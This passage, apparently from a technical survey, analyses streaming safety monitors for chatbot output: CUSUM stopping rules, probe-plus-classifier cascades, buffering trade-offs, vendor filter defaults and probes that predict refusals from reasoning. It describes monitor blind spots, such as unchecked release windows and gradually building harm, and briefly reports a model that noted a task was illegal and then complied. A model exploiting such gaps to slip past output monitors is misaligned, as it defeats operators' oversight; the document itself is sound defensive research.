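Take an invented detector that flags 10% of harmless tokens and 60% of harmful ones. A flag adds $\ln(0.6/0.1) = 1.79$ to the sum, and a token without a flag adds $\ln(0.4/0.9) = -0.81$. In the following run, the text turns harmful at token 8:

| Token | Flagged | Wald's sum | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | −0.81 | 0 |
| 2 | no | −1.62 | 0 |
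| 3 | yes | 0.17 | 1.79 |
| 4 | no | −0.64 | 0.98 |
| 5 | no | −1.45 | 0.17 |
| 6 | no | −2.26 | 0 |
| 7 | no | −3.07 | 0 |
| 8 (onset) | yes | −1.28 | 1.79 |
| 9 | yes | 0.51 | 3.58 |
| 10 | no | −0.30 | 2.77 |
| 11 | yes | 1.49 | 4.56 |
| 12 | yes | 3.28 | 6.36 |

The score in Wald's test crosses the lower limit at token 7, so the test classifies the answer as harmless and stops checking one token before the harm begins. Even without a lower limit, the harmless opening would have lowered the score, and the harmful part would have had to make up the difference before it could trigger an alarm. CUSUM avoids this delay because its score cannot fall below zero. With a threshold of 4, it raises an alarm at token 11, three tokens after the onset, and the false flag at token 3 has no lasting effect.

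A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but delays detection. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with simulated data whose average shifts very slightly at observation 500. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the shift 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have made it react faster, but it would already have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

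Gary Lorden turned this trade-off into a precise problem in 1971. As *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, explains, the aim is to keep the average time to a false alarm above a chosen level and, within that constraint, to minimise the expected delay in the worst case. Lorden proved that CUSUM comes close to the best possible result when false alarms are rare. If the detector may raise one false alarm per $\gamma$ observations, the delay is roughly

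$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{D}$$

where $D$ is the average value of $\ell$ after the change, a measure of how clearly harmful text differs from harmless text. In the invented example $D$ is 0.75. One false alarm per 10,000 tokens would then mean an average delay of about 12 tokens, and one per million about 18. Cutting false alarms a hundredfold costs only six more tokens, because the delay grows with the logarithm of $\gamma$. Doubling $D$ would halve the delay.

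### How well the theory fits text

These results require independent observations, known distributions before and after the change, and a change that is abrupt and lasts. Text meets none of these conditions reliably. Neighbouring scores are highly correlated, so ten high scores in a row may contain little more evidence than one. A chemistry lesson scores higher throughout than a recipe, so no single distribution describes harmless text. Harm may build up gradually, as in the list of ridicule, or last for only one sentence. In Itkin's data, a hallucinated passage lasted about 11 tokens on average, so a detector that needs 12 tokens of evidence would often be too late.

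Itkin tested several detectors on 2,700 answers, 943 of which contained hallucinations. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the shortest delay theoretically possible was an estimated 1.3 tokens. CUSUM, using scores from a neural network, took 11.5 tokens and caught only 24% of the onsets. One false alarm per 100 tokens is far too many for a real service, since the average answer was longer than that. Hallucinations may be harder to spot than bomb instructions, so these numbers don't carry over directly to safety detectors.

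Improving the detector increased speed more than adding CUSUM did. A simple linear detector that scored each token separately took 30.8 tokens. Replacing it with a better detector that still scored each token separately saved 12.9 tokens, and adding CUSUM saved another 4.5. This suggests that developers have more to gain from improving the score than from refining the stopping rule.

Schirmer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they compared their single threshold with *e-valuator*, a modern relative of Wald's test. E-valuator learns from earlier answers how much more likely bad answers are than good ones to produce a given sequence of scores. It raises an alarm when this ratio reaches $1/\alpha$, for example 100 for a false alarm limit of 1%. If the ratio is exact, the limit holds for answers of any length, even if the scores are correlated. But e-valuator has to estimate the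 ratio, and in some of Schirmer and colleagues' tests on maths problems the false alarm rate exceeded the limit.

On the Streaming Content Monitor's scores, the single threshold caught more harmful answers than e-valuator and caught them earlier. On a set of adversarial conversations, a version of e-valuator with a less cautious alarm limit caught the most, though it was slower. The scores for those conversations came from Llama Guard, a detector not trained for unfinished text. Every rule missed more than a fifth of the harmful cases there, while the best rules missed almost none with the Streaming Content Monitor.

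CUSUM may be more useful across a whole conversation, where each message adds a little evidence. *SafeDream* (2026) converts the risk score of each turn to log-odds, subtracts the average for harmless conversations, and accumulates the result. When the total is high but still below the alarm level, the system runs a more compute-intensive analysis. With this baseline, the increments in harmless conversations average zero, so the total has no tendency to fall and can drift upward over many turns. Itkin set the baseline halfway between the harmless and harmful averages, so the total tends to fall on harmless text.

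### Sending suspicious exchanges to a second detector

A high score can also trigger a closer look instead of a stop. In Constitutional Classifiers++, Cunningham and colleagues' full system, the probe reads every exchange while Claude writes. If its score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a larger detector, a version of the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic trained for this task. The final score combines both logits:

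$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{detector}}$$

If the probe gives +2 and the larger detector gives −4, the result is −0.7, which corresponds to a probability of about 33%. The larger detector can therefore outweigh a moderately confident probe.

A false alarm from the probe only triggers some extra computation, so its threshold can be low. A low threshold also means the probe misses fewer harmful exchanges, which matters because the larger detector checks only the exchanges that the probe flags. If the probe flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the larger detector confirms 97% of those, overall recall is 95%.

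The arrangement works best when the two detectors make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attempted jailbreaks, the probe's scores correlated less with the larger detector's scores than the scores of two separate language-model detectors did with each other. The probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests, an error the second stage can correct.

The system ran in a shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, scoring real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without affecting users. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the larger detector. The system flagged 0.05% of the traffic, so about 50 in every 100,000 queries would have ended in a refusal.

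Anthropic had reported a rate of 0.38% for the first version of the system in 2025. The improvement looks smaller in the newer paper's comparison, where the previous generation flagged 0.073% of production traffic. Two intermediate designs, which cost more to run, flagged 0.038% and 0.036%, slightly less than the final design's 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, so it includes any correct stops. The system also screens only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a detector for every kind of harmful content would flag more.

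The savings in computation are clearer:

| System | Computation relative to the previous generation |
|---|---|
| Previous generation: separate detectors for requests and answers | 100% |
| One larger detector reading every exchange | 150% |
| Small language model first, larger one for about 10% of traffic | 27.8% |
| Probe first, larger detector for about 5.5% of traffic | 3.5% |

Most of the last reduction comes from removing the small language model, which used about a third as much compute per exchange as the larger detector but had to process every exchange. If the larger detector uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the average with the small model was about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The probe adds almost nothing, so the average without the small model is about 0.055 units, or about an eighth as much. According to Anthropic, the whole system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to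 run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

In more than 1,700 hours of adversarial testing, the testers found one serious weakness and no method that worked on all the test questions.

### How many stops are correct

When 1 answer in 1,000 is harmful, a false positive rate of about 5% makes nearly all stops wrong, as the HaloGuard example showed. Lower rates help a great deal. Suppose a service produces a million answers with that share of harmful ones, and its detector has a recall of 95%. It correctly stops 950 of the 1,000 harmful answers. The number of false stops depends on the other 999,000:

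| False positive rate | Acceptable answers stopped | Share of stops that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | about 500 | 66% |
| 0.38% | about 3,800 | 20% |
| 5% | about 50,000 | 2% |

A detector that stops an answer at the first flag could wrongly flag only about one token in two million if it is to wrongly stop no more than 0.05% of answers, assuming independent errors and 1,000-token answers.

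False positive rates from benchmarks are a poor guide to live traffic. HaloGuard 2.0 wrongly flagged 14.3% of acceptable answers across its six English benchmarks, but those benchmarks contain many answers on dangerous subjects, while most everyday requests are clearly harmless. A service needs to measure the rate on its own traffic, and separately on sensitive subjects, because its false stops will probably be concentrated among people with legitimate questions about those subjects.

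The 66% is not an estimate for Claude. If 1 in 1,000 of Claude's exchanges had been harmful and the system had caught 95% of them, correct flags alone would have been 0.095% of traffic, almost twice the total it flagged. Either harmful exchanges were rarer than 1 in 1,000 or the system missed many of them. If only 1 in 100,000 were harmful, about 2% of the stops made by a detector with the same recall and a false positive rate of 0.05% would be correct.

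## How much of an answer is seen before it is stopped

Even a correct stop can come too late, because the detector usually has to process some harmful text before its stopping rule takes effect, and computing the result takes a moment. The exposure is the harmful text that reaches the user before the stop, and a service can reduce it by briefly holding text back.

### One answer, five arrangements

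Suppose a chatbot writes 50 tokens a second, so a 400-token answer takes eight seconds. Each sentence is 20 tokens long, and the harm begins at token 211, halfway through the eleventh sentence. The detector needs 12 harmful tokens before it can flag the answer, then takes another 0.04 seconds to return its result, during which the chatbot writes two more tokens.

| What the service does | Wait for the first words | Harmful tokens shown |
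|---|---|---|
| Shows text at once and checks it alongside | almost none | 14 |
| Always holds back the latest 10 tokens | 0.2 s | 4 |
| Always holds back the latest 20 tokens | 0.4 s | 0 |
| Releases each sentence after checking it | 0.44 s | 10 |
| Withholds the whole answer until the end | 8.04 s | 0 |

For the first three rows, the exposure in tokens is

$$\max(0,\; k + vL - B)$$

where $k$ is the number of harmful tokens the detector needs, $v$ the chatbot's speed, $L$ the time the detector takes and $B$ the number of tokens in the buffer. With ten tokens held back, that is 12 + 2 − 10 = 4. The user pays for the buffer only once, at the start. After that, text appears at its usual speed, and the service can release the last tokens as soon as the detector has checked them.

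Releasing whole sentences exposes the user to more harmful text here than the 20-token buffer does, although the first words take about as long to appear. The end of a sentence is released as soon as the sentence passes its check, before the detector has processed what follows. The eleventh sentence contains only ten harmful tokens, two fewer than the detector needs to flag it, so the user sees all ten. If the harm had begun with the first word of a sentence, the user would have seen none of it. The average exposure over all 20 possible starting positions is 3.3 tokens.

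Kavumba and colleagues ran a timing test whose deadline was the end of the sentence in which the harm begins. This deadline suits a service that releases only checked sentences, because it would have shown none of that sentence by then. A service that shows text at once could have shown nearly all of it.

Withholding the whole answer until it has been checked prevents readers from seeing text that is later stopped, but the wait grows with the length of the answer. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output*, part of the documentation for its NeMo Guardrails software, gives timings for 20 requests to GPT-4o. The first token arrived after 0.55 seconds on average with streaming and 3.68 seconds without it, and the longest wait was 7.4 seconds. Some of the time saved by streaming came from showing text before checking it.

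### SentGuard

The system in *SentGuard*, published in June 2026, releases text in checked pieces. The chatbot writes into a hidden buffer. At each punctuation mark, the detector reads the question and the whole answer so far while the chatbot writes the next piece. If the verdict is "safe", the checked piece appears on the screen. The paper calls these pieces sentences, but they average only about ten tokens.

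The detector is a 4-billion-parameter language model that writes "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe", followed by its evidence. In the main tests, "uncertain" counted as unsafe. Its developers trained it on StreamSafe, a dataset they built from about 8,900 complete conversations and 52,600 partial ones cut from them. StreamSafe covers eight kinds of harm, including violence, self-harm, copyright violations and the disclosure of personal information. The detector reads the model's reasoning as well as its answer in the test set's 1,200 complete conversations.

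Across five benchmarks, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of harmful answers within the first two pieces and wrongly flagged 7.41% of acceptable answers. Including StreamSafe among the five favours SentGuard. On the other four, SentGuard flagged an average of 90.7% of harmful answers within two pieces, compared with 77.8% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream, with similar false positive rates (8.1% and 8.5%).

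These figures count pieces from the start of the answer, so they don't directly measure how much harmful text the user saw. If the first piece is harmful and the flag comes at the second, the user has already seen the harmful piece. SentGuard flagged 80.1% of harmful answers at the first piece, before any text had appeared. On StreamSafe, the share was 54.6%.

To estimate the delay, the developers replayed test answers with an average of 160 tokens in 16 pieces, or about ten tokens per piece. Each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the chatbot for every check would add 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. If each check runs while the chatbot writes the next piece, only the last check adds delay, and the answer finishes 36 milliseconds late. This works as long as a piece takes longer to write than to check. At 50 tokens a second, ten tokens take 200 milliseconds to write, but at 320 tokens a second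 they take 31, which is less than the time for a check, and the total delay rises to about a tenth of a second.

The 36 milliseconds apply to the end of the answer. The first words appear only after the first piece is complete and checked, which takes about 0.24 seconds at 50 tokens a second.

### When the detector is slower than the chatbot

A slow detector delays the answer if the system holds text back until the detector has checked it; otherwise, the user sees more of a harmful answer before it is stopped.

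Lenin and colleagues timed the detector HaloGuard 2.0 on one H100, a data-centre chip. Scoring the next token took 22.2 milliseconds when it monitored one answer and 23.7 when it monitored 64 at once. Most of the time for a single answer goes into launching the computation, so monitoring 63 more adds little. Averaged over the 64 answers, scoring took 0.37 milliseconds per token.

Lenin and colleagues treat the 0.37 milliseconds as the relevant figure for a busy service. It is the right one for cost, since it means that one chip can score about 2,700 tokens a second. At that rate, a 160-token answer takes about 0.06 seconds of computation, while SentGuard's 16 checks take 0.58 seconds. (SentGuard could probably narrow the gap by checking many answers together.)

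Delay, however, depends on the 23.7 milliseconds that each token must wait for its score. A chatbot that writes 50 tokens a second produces one every 20 milliseconds. A detector that scores one token per step can score only 42 tokens a second in each answer, so it falls steadily behind. In the example above, it would reach token 222, the twelfth harmful one, after 5.3 seconds. By then the chatbot would have shown 263 tokens, and the exposure would be 53 tokens instead of 14. If the text waited for the detector, the answer would take 9.5 seconds instead of eight.

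Neither problem arises with a chatbot that writes 30 tokens a second, because each token takes 33 milliseconds. With faster chatbots, the detector could catch up by scoring several waiting tokens in one pass. Lenin and colleagues also expect that a standard way of reducing launch time, which they did not use, would make single-answer scoring much faster. The time per step hardly changes with the length of the answer, at least up to about 1,000 tokens.

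Wei and colleagues measured how much a detector called ADTGuard slows the chatbot down. It added about 2.3 milliseconds per token, so an answer of 1,024 tokens took 21.7 seconds instead of 19.3, or 12% longer. With a 1,000-token prompt, the first token arrived after 127 milliseconds, including the detector's first verdict, instead of 104. Few people would notice either change while reading, though the longer total could matter to a program that needs the complete answer.

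### What large providers offer

The main commercial services let developers choose between checking text before release and checking it afterwards:

| Service | Default when streaming | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure OpenAI | Check each chunk, then release it | Release at once, check alongside |
| Amazon Bedrock | Check each chunk, then release it | Release at once, check alongside |
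| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails | Release each chunk, then check it | Check each chunk, then release it |

Microsoft's *Content streaming* recommends the default mode for chatbots in regulated industries and the alternative, Asynchronous Filter, for uses such as internal programming tools. Asynchronous Filter shows text token by token, and Microsoft guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the violation. That is roughly 250 tokens of English, or five seconds at 50 tokens a second. The mode is now generally available, though an older version of the documentation, Microsoft's *Content filtering*, described it as a preview for approved customers.

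In an example from Microsoft, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the filter for protected material ends the stream. The final notice covers text up to character 1,056, but the service had already sent nearly 1,000 of those characters without checking them. Microsoft says material flagged after release may not qualify for its Customer Copyright Commitment, under which it defends customers against copyright claims.

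Amazon Bedrock, a service for running models from several companies, has two modes for filtering streamed responses, synchronous and asynchronous. The asynchronous mode blocks only the chunks that follow a detection, according to *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. For agents, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters between checks, about a quarter of a second of text at 50 tokens a second. A longer interval means fewer checks and larger chunks.

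NVIDIA says its NeMo Guardrails software checks the complete answer before returning it when streaming is off. Once a developer turns streaming on, the default is to release text first and check it in chunks of 200 tokens. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* describes this default. In the example answer, the second chunk runs from token 201 to token 400, so the user would receive all 190 harmful tokens before the software checks them. Changing the `stream_first` setting makes the software check text before releasing it, but if the model generates 50 tokens a second, the first words then take more than four seconds to appear. Chunks of 50 tokens would cut the wait to about one second but require four times as many checks.

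By default, each check in NeMo Guardrails also covers the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk, which helps when a sentence crosses the boundary. A check could still miss harm that becomes clear only in combination with something said 100 tokens before the boundary.

None of these filters can withdraw text once it has reached the customer's application. The application has to remove it, and Microsoft's notices include the character positions of the passage to remove. At 50 tokens a second, text appears about ten times faster than most people read, so a quick removal may come before the user reaches the harmful part. Removal doesn't help if the harm is in the first line or if a program is saving the stream. Text that vanishes from the screen can also cause other problems.

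### Matching the buffer to the harm

For insults and crude language, checking the answer as it appears is usually enough. The user may see a few offensive words, but stopping there still prevents most of the abuse, and hiding those words isn't worth delaying every answer.

When an answer may contain dangerous instructions, the service should hold the newest text in a buffer before showing it. A dozen tokens from the middle of a synthesis route are rarely usable, but the next sentence may contain the quantity or temperature that someone was missing. Holding back 20 tokens or a sentence delays the start by less than half a second, which seems acceptable on subjects where such answers are likely. The buffer should be longer than the text the detector typically needs plus whatever the chatbot writes while the detector is working. When the answer is a single word, such as the name of a poison,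 the service can withhold all of it with almost no delay.

A short buffer does little against harm that builds up gradually. In Wei and colleagues' list of disguised ridicule, the first suggestions would have passed through a 20-token buffer and reached the user long before the score passed the threshold. To keep them off the screen, the service would have to withhold the whole answer, which takes nearly five seconds to generate at 50 tokens a second. That delay is hard to justify for mild ridicule, though it might be reasonable in a product for children.

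Private identifiers need the strictest treatment, because a password or phone number takes only a few tokens and the harm occurs once someone has it. Yet Bedrock cannot mask sensitive information in asynchronous mode. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* lists a filter for personal information in answers, but that filter is still in preview and off by default. Cutting at punctuation is also risky, because a simple splitter like SentGuard's would divide an email address at its first full stop and might release the first part.

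Detecting identifiers with a fixed format doesn't require a language model. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, built a monitor that checks for exact text patterns before releasing each chunk. Across about 200,000 test cases, its decisions always matched those of a full rescan. But it withholds only the chunk that completes the pattern. If a similar monitor looked for 16-digit card numbers and one arrived in four chunks of four digits, the user would see the first 12 digits.

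To protect the whole card number, the service has to hold back every digit until it has ruled out a match. This need not delay ordinary prose, because the service has to hold text only while it could still be the start of an identifier. Names and home addresses have no fixed form, so keeping them off the screen still requires a learned detector and a buffer long enough for the detector to recognise them.

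## How early an answer shows that it will be harmful

A short buffer protects the user only if the detector recognises harm soon after it begins. Some published results suggest that a detector needs very little text to do this. In tests by Li, Sheng and colleagues, the Streaming Content Monitor caught about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of their tokens and more than 80% within the first 30%. On average, it stopped a harmful answer after 18% of its tokens.

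The monitor lost almost no accuracy by being this fast. Its three versions, with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, had macro F1 scores of 95.6%, 97.9% and 97.5%. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and acceptable answers. The largest version flagged 97.2% of harmful answers and 2.3% of acceptable ones.

These percentages are measured from the start of the answer, though, not from the onset of harm. Harmful answers in the dataset average 416 words in 21 sentences, so 18% of one is about 75 words, or four sentences. About 46% of the sentences in these answers are harmful, and harmful words are spread fairly evenly throughout, so the first four sentences would contain about two harmful ones on average. The monitor gives its warning early in the answer, but these figures don't show that the warning comes before the harm starts.

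### Training the monitor

Li, Sheng and colleagues began with about 43,600 answers, some from the safety dataset WildGuard and some they generated themselves. A language model labelled each sentence as harmful or harmless. They kept the 29,082 answers whose sentence labels matched the label of the whole answer, with at least one harmful sentence in a harmful answer and none in an acceptable one. This filter removes labelling errors, but probably also many borderline cases. The test answers come from the same filtered set, so the test is likely to be easier than real traffic.

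One method uses grammar to turn sentence labels into word labels. It labels the nouns, verbs and adjectives in a harmful sentence as harmful, but not words such as "the" and "with". In "Mix the powder with the acid", the harmful words would be "mix", "powder" and "acid". This is crude, since none of those words is harmful alone, but it worked better than two more elaborate methods. The grammatical labels gave a 1.5-billion-parameter monitor a macro F1 of 97.9%. The score was 89.9% with labels made by comparing each word's probability under a model with safety training and a model without it, and 92.8% with labels made by asking GPT-4o-mini to delete words until the answer became harmless.

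The monitor also learns from the answer as a whole. During training, an extra scorer reads the last token and estimates the probability $c_{\text{whole}}$ that the finished answer is harmful. A further loss term connects this estimate to the highest score of any single token, $c_{\text{token}}$:

$$L = -\ln\left(1 - c_{\text{whole}} + c_{\text{whole}}\, c_{\text{token}}\right)$$

If the estimate for the whole answer is 0.9 but the highest token score is 0.2, the loss is 1.27. Raising one token's score to 0.9 reduces the loss to 0.09. The term therefore pushes the monitor to score at least one token as harmful when it judges the whole answer harmful. For the largest version, adding the term reduced the share of harmful answers missed from 7.6% to 2.8% but raised the false positive rate from 0.7% to 2.3%.

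The extra scorer needs a finished answer, so the researchers remove it after training. They wanted it to make the token scores partly reflect what comes later in the answer. But the formula rewards a high score anywhere in a harmful answer, including the last line, so this term doesn't specifically encourage early warnings.

### Giving fragments to a detector trained on whole answers

A service that already has a detector for finished answers could run it on unfinished ones. Li, Sheng and colleagues tried this with a 7-billion-parameter detector that rescored the answer after every token. Its macro F1 was 92.75% on finished answers and 78.60% on unfinished ones, even though it could stop an answer only after ten tokens had scored at least 0.9.

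The detector hadn't become less sensitive. It missed fewer harmful answers than before, but it stopped more than a third of the acceptable ones. Its results were almost the same as those of the earlier rule that flags every answer to a harmful prompt:

| | Detector on finished answers | Same detector on growing answers | Flag every answer to a harmful prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 92.3% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
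| False positive rate | 6.7% | 36.8% | 37.5% |
| Precision | 91.6% | 67.9% | 67.5% |
| Macro F1 | 92.8% | 78.6% | 78.3% |

The last column is calculated from the composition of the whole dataset, while the detector's results come from the tenth of it used as the test set. Similar totals don't prove that the detector flagged the same answers as the rule would. But it seems likely that a detector that had never been trained on fragments relied on the prompt, the only complete part of the exchange. Smaller detectors had lower false positive rates on growing answers, at 20.8% with 1.5 billion parameters and 12.4% with 0.5 billion.

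The Streaming Content Monitor does much better than the rule. Its largest version wrongly flagged at most about 6% of the acceptable answers to harmful prompts, a figure that assumes all its false alarms were on such answers. It can therefore tell a refusal from compliance. In one answer that condemned poaching and then offered a guide to it, the monitor responded to the "However" that joined the two parts.

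The first few words are often enough to tell refusal from compliance, however, since an answer that opens with an apology is usually a refusal and one that opens with "Sure" usually isn't. Harmless questions that lead to harmful answers, like the pesticide question, are harder cases, but the dataset has only 160 of them. About 16 would have been in the test set, too few to affect the results much.

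### Timing measured from the harmful sentence

A better measure of speed starts from the harm itself. In the timing test that Kavumba and colleagues ran on 813 harmful answers, the deadline is the end of the sentence marked as the first harmful one. The Qwen team, who built the test set, left out answers on which the annotators disagreed. The table compares StreamGuard with Qwen's own detector:

| Detector | On time | Late | Missed |
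|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard, 8 billion parameters | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| StreamGuard, 1 billion parameters | 92.9% | 1.6% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion parameters, strict mode | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

Although StreamGuard learns to forecast harm, it was on time about as often as Qwen3Guard-Stream. Of the answers that each large detector caught, StreamGuard was on time for 97.4% and Qwen3Guard-Stream for 97.6%. StreamGuard's lead comes from missing fewer answers. It may still react a few words sooner within the sentence, but this test cannot show that.

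The test also doesn't penalize detectors for stopping too soon, because it contains no acceptable answers and sets no limit on how early a stop may come. A detector that stopped every answer at the second token would get a nearly perfect score. When Kavumba and colleagues trained StreamGuard on the most harmful of the sampled continuations instead of the average, the on-time share rose to 95.1%, but the detector also stopped more acceptable answers on XSTest-Response.

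The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* applies a stricter measure to the same 813 answers. The first flagged token must fall inside the marked sentence, so a flag that comes too early is also an error. Qwen3Guard-Stream met this standard in about 86% of the answers.

Neither measure is very informative about harm that starts late, because only about 73 of the answers turn harmful after the first sentence. A detector that missed all of these but caught the rest would still be on time for 91% of the answers.

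### One prompt, two answers

Lenin and colleagues designed a test that a detector cannot pass by reading only the prompt. They wrote two answers to each of 332 prompts. One answer is acceptable throughout, and the other starts harmlessly but turns harmful partway through. A detector handles a pair correctly if it flags only the harmful answer.

They ran the test on HaloGuard 2.0 after the first of its two phases of training. At that stage it got 13.9% of the pairs right. The table gives the approximate number of pairs for each outcome. For comparison, the last column shows what would happen if the detector flagged the same number of harmful and acceptable answers, but its verdict on one answer had no connection with its verdict on the other:

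| What the detector flagged | Pairs | Expected with unrelated verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Only the harmful answer | 46 | 107 |
| Both answers | 152 | 91 |
| Neither answer | 134 | 73 |
| Only the acceptable answer | 0 | 61 |

The detector raised 152 false alarms on acceptable answers, and each time it also flagged the harmful answer to the same prompt. Lenin and colleagues argue that a detector that read the answers would sometimes get a pair backwards, flagging only the acceptable one. This argument is not enough on its own, because a perfect detector would never get a pair backwards either, but this detector was far from perfect. If something in the acceptable answers, such as a suspicious word, had triggered it, some of the false alarms should have occurred in pairs where it missed the harmful answer. The simplest explanation is that the prompt, which both answers shared, caused the false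 alarms.

The timing supports this. In the harmful answers, the detector's first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harmful content began. These early flags are weak evidence that the detector could predict harm from a harmless opening, because it also flagged nearly half of the acceptable answers.

An intermediate version of the detector gave similar evidence on ordinary benchmarks. At the first token of the answer, its score was 0.59 for acceptable answers it later flagged and 0.24 for those it passed. It had processed only the prompt and one token by then, so nearly all of that difference must have come from the prompt.

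A detector like this adds little to a check of the request. It stops good answers to alarming questions and lets through harmful answers to questions that sound innocent. It got 46 pairs right, so the answers had some effect on its verdicts, but it gave both answers the same verdict in the other 86% of pairs.

The cause was the training data. The first phase of training used 478,532 answers, of which 144,721 were harmful. Lenin and colleagues had labelled every token by whether it came before or after the harm began, which should have taught the detector when to react. But about 98% of the harmful answers (all except 3,122) were harmful from the first token, so their labels never changed. Models that are willing to answer a harmful request usually start straight away. On data like this, a detector can do well by deciding before the answer begins.

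The Streaming Content Monitor and StreamGuard learned from data with a similar weakness, because nearly all the harmful answers in it followed harmful prompts. Some of their apparent speed in detecting harm may therefore come from cues in the request. Testing them on matched pairs would show how much.

### Training on matched pairs

For the second phase, Lenin and colleagues built 106,043 answers based on the first detector's mistakes. Each acceptable answer has a harmful counterpart to the same prompt, with similar wording and length. About half of the harmful answers open with something harmless, such as a caveat, an overview or a refusal. The harmless opening and the harmful continuation come from separate generation steps, so the exact point where the harm begins is known. Errors within 16 tokens of that point count three times as much in the loss as other errors.

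Two failed experiments show why the pairs need such care. In one, the researchers relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding harmful counterparts. The false positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 points, because the detector began to treat whole topics as safe.

In the other, the two answers in a pair came from different language models. The share of correct pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but average F1 on the six standard benchmarks improved by only 0.16 points. The detector had probably learned, at least in part, to recognise which model had written the harmful answers. The researchers then took both answers from the same model. Because a detector can score well on a matched-pair test by using a shortcut like this, a high score needs support from other tests.

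Training on the new pairs taught the detector to read the answer, but it also squeezed its scores closer together, so that no single threshold separated harmful from acceptable answers as well as before. Lenin and colleagues therefore blended the two detectors by averaging their weights:

$$\theta = (1 - a)\,\theta_{\text{first}} + a\,\theta_{\text{corrected}}$$

The released version of HaloGuard 2.0 uses $a = 0.5$, an equal blend. In an earlier round of this work, the researchers also tried other values. Using the corrected detector alone instead of the equal blend raised onset recall, a measure of how well the detector catches harm that begins partway through, from 47.6% to 72.6%. It also lowered average F1 on the benchmarks from 81.0% to 76.3%, or about one point for every five points of onset recall gained.

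Choosing the equal blend favoured the benchmarks. It raised average F1 from 72.8% to 83.6% in the final round and cut false positives from 1,465 to 912. The largest gains were on XSTest-Response and WildGuardTest, which contain many acceptable answers to alarming prompts. But in the earlier round, the equal blend had an onset recall below 50%. Where answers like the pesticide one are the main concern, a service would do better with more weight on the corrected detector. Lenin and colleagues make a similar suggestion for services where early detection matters more than F1.

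Part of the conflict probably comes from the benchmarks. If most harmful test answers are harmful from the start, judging the prompt often works, and a detector that stops doing so scores lower. The matched pairs are also biased towards detectors trained on the corrective data, because the same process produced both.

Relying on the opening of the answer is another risky shortcut. An earlier version of HaloGuard let a harmful answer through if it began with a single sentence of refusal. The second phase addresses this with answers that refuse and then comply. The multilingual version has less protection, because its main dataset doesn't mark where the harm begins and so treats every harmful answer as harmful from the first token.

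### Predicting the answer from the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, often at much greater length than the answer. A detector that reads this reasoning could warn of a harmful answer before it begins. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested how much of the reasoning such a detector needs. They gave harmful requests to open reasoning models, cut the reasoning off after each sentence, and had the model answer from there. A probe then used the activations at the end of a sentence to predict whether the answer would be safe.

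All the requests were harmful, so the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising a harmful request, but it could still learn which ones the model tends to refuse. The probe's F1, which in this study measures how well it identifies safe answers, was about 50% before the model had written any reasoning and rose steadily to between 75% and 80% once the reasoning was complete. Chan and colleagues conclude that a reliable prediction requires seeing about half of the reasoning.

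On the same benchmark, random guesses in proportion to the number of safe answers had an F1 of 27%. Using the request alone therefore raised the F1 by about 23 points, and adding the reasoning raised it by roughly as much again. Few other results separate these two contributions.

The activations predicted harmful answers better than the text did. On one model's complete reasoning, the probe had an F1 of 69.1%, while GPT-4.1-nano, which read the reasoning as text, had 52.1%. Detectors that looked for harmful content in the reasoning also scored about 52%. The reasoning text can make a harmful answer look safe or a safe answer look harmful. In one case, a model wrote in its reasoning that the task was illegal and that it shouldn't respond, then gave the instructions anyway.

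People also found the task hard. Seven computer science students read the reasoning and predicted the outcome, but the probe did better after training on only 100 examples. Students who had studied those examples did worse than students who hadn't, apparently because they had picked up on irrelevant features such as the length of the reasoning.

### How soon the outcome is settled

The outcome may be predictable even earlier. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained probes on four open models to predict from the first token of the reasoning whether the model would refuse. The probes reached an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen refusal gets a higher score than a randomly chosen compliant answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

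By then the model has read the whole request but written almost nothing. The first word of its reasoning was nearly useless as a predictor, so the information must be in the activations, where it appears mostly at the very end of the prompt. Ri and colleagues compared their probe with a detector that saw that first word, not with one that read the request, so their result doesn't show that the model has already decided how to answer. Models refuse blatant requests more readily than subtle ones, so the probe may partly be measuring how blatant the request is.

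Another of their experiments is better evidence that the outcome settles early. For each request, they generated eight pieces of reasoning, cut each one off at several points, and generated eight answers from every cut. If $q$ is the share of refusals among those answers, then

$$4q(1-q)$$

is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. After a fifth of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2. For comparison, 19 refusals and one compliant answer would give 0.19. Later reasoning therefore seldom changed the outcome.

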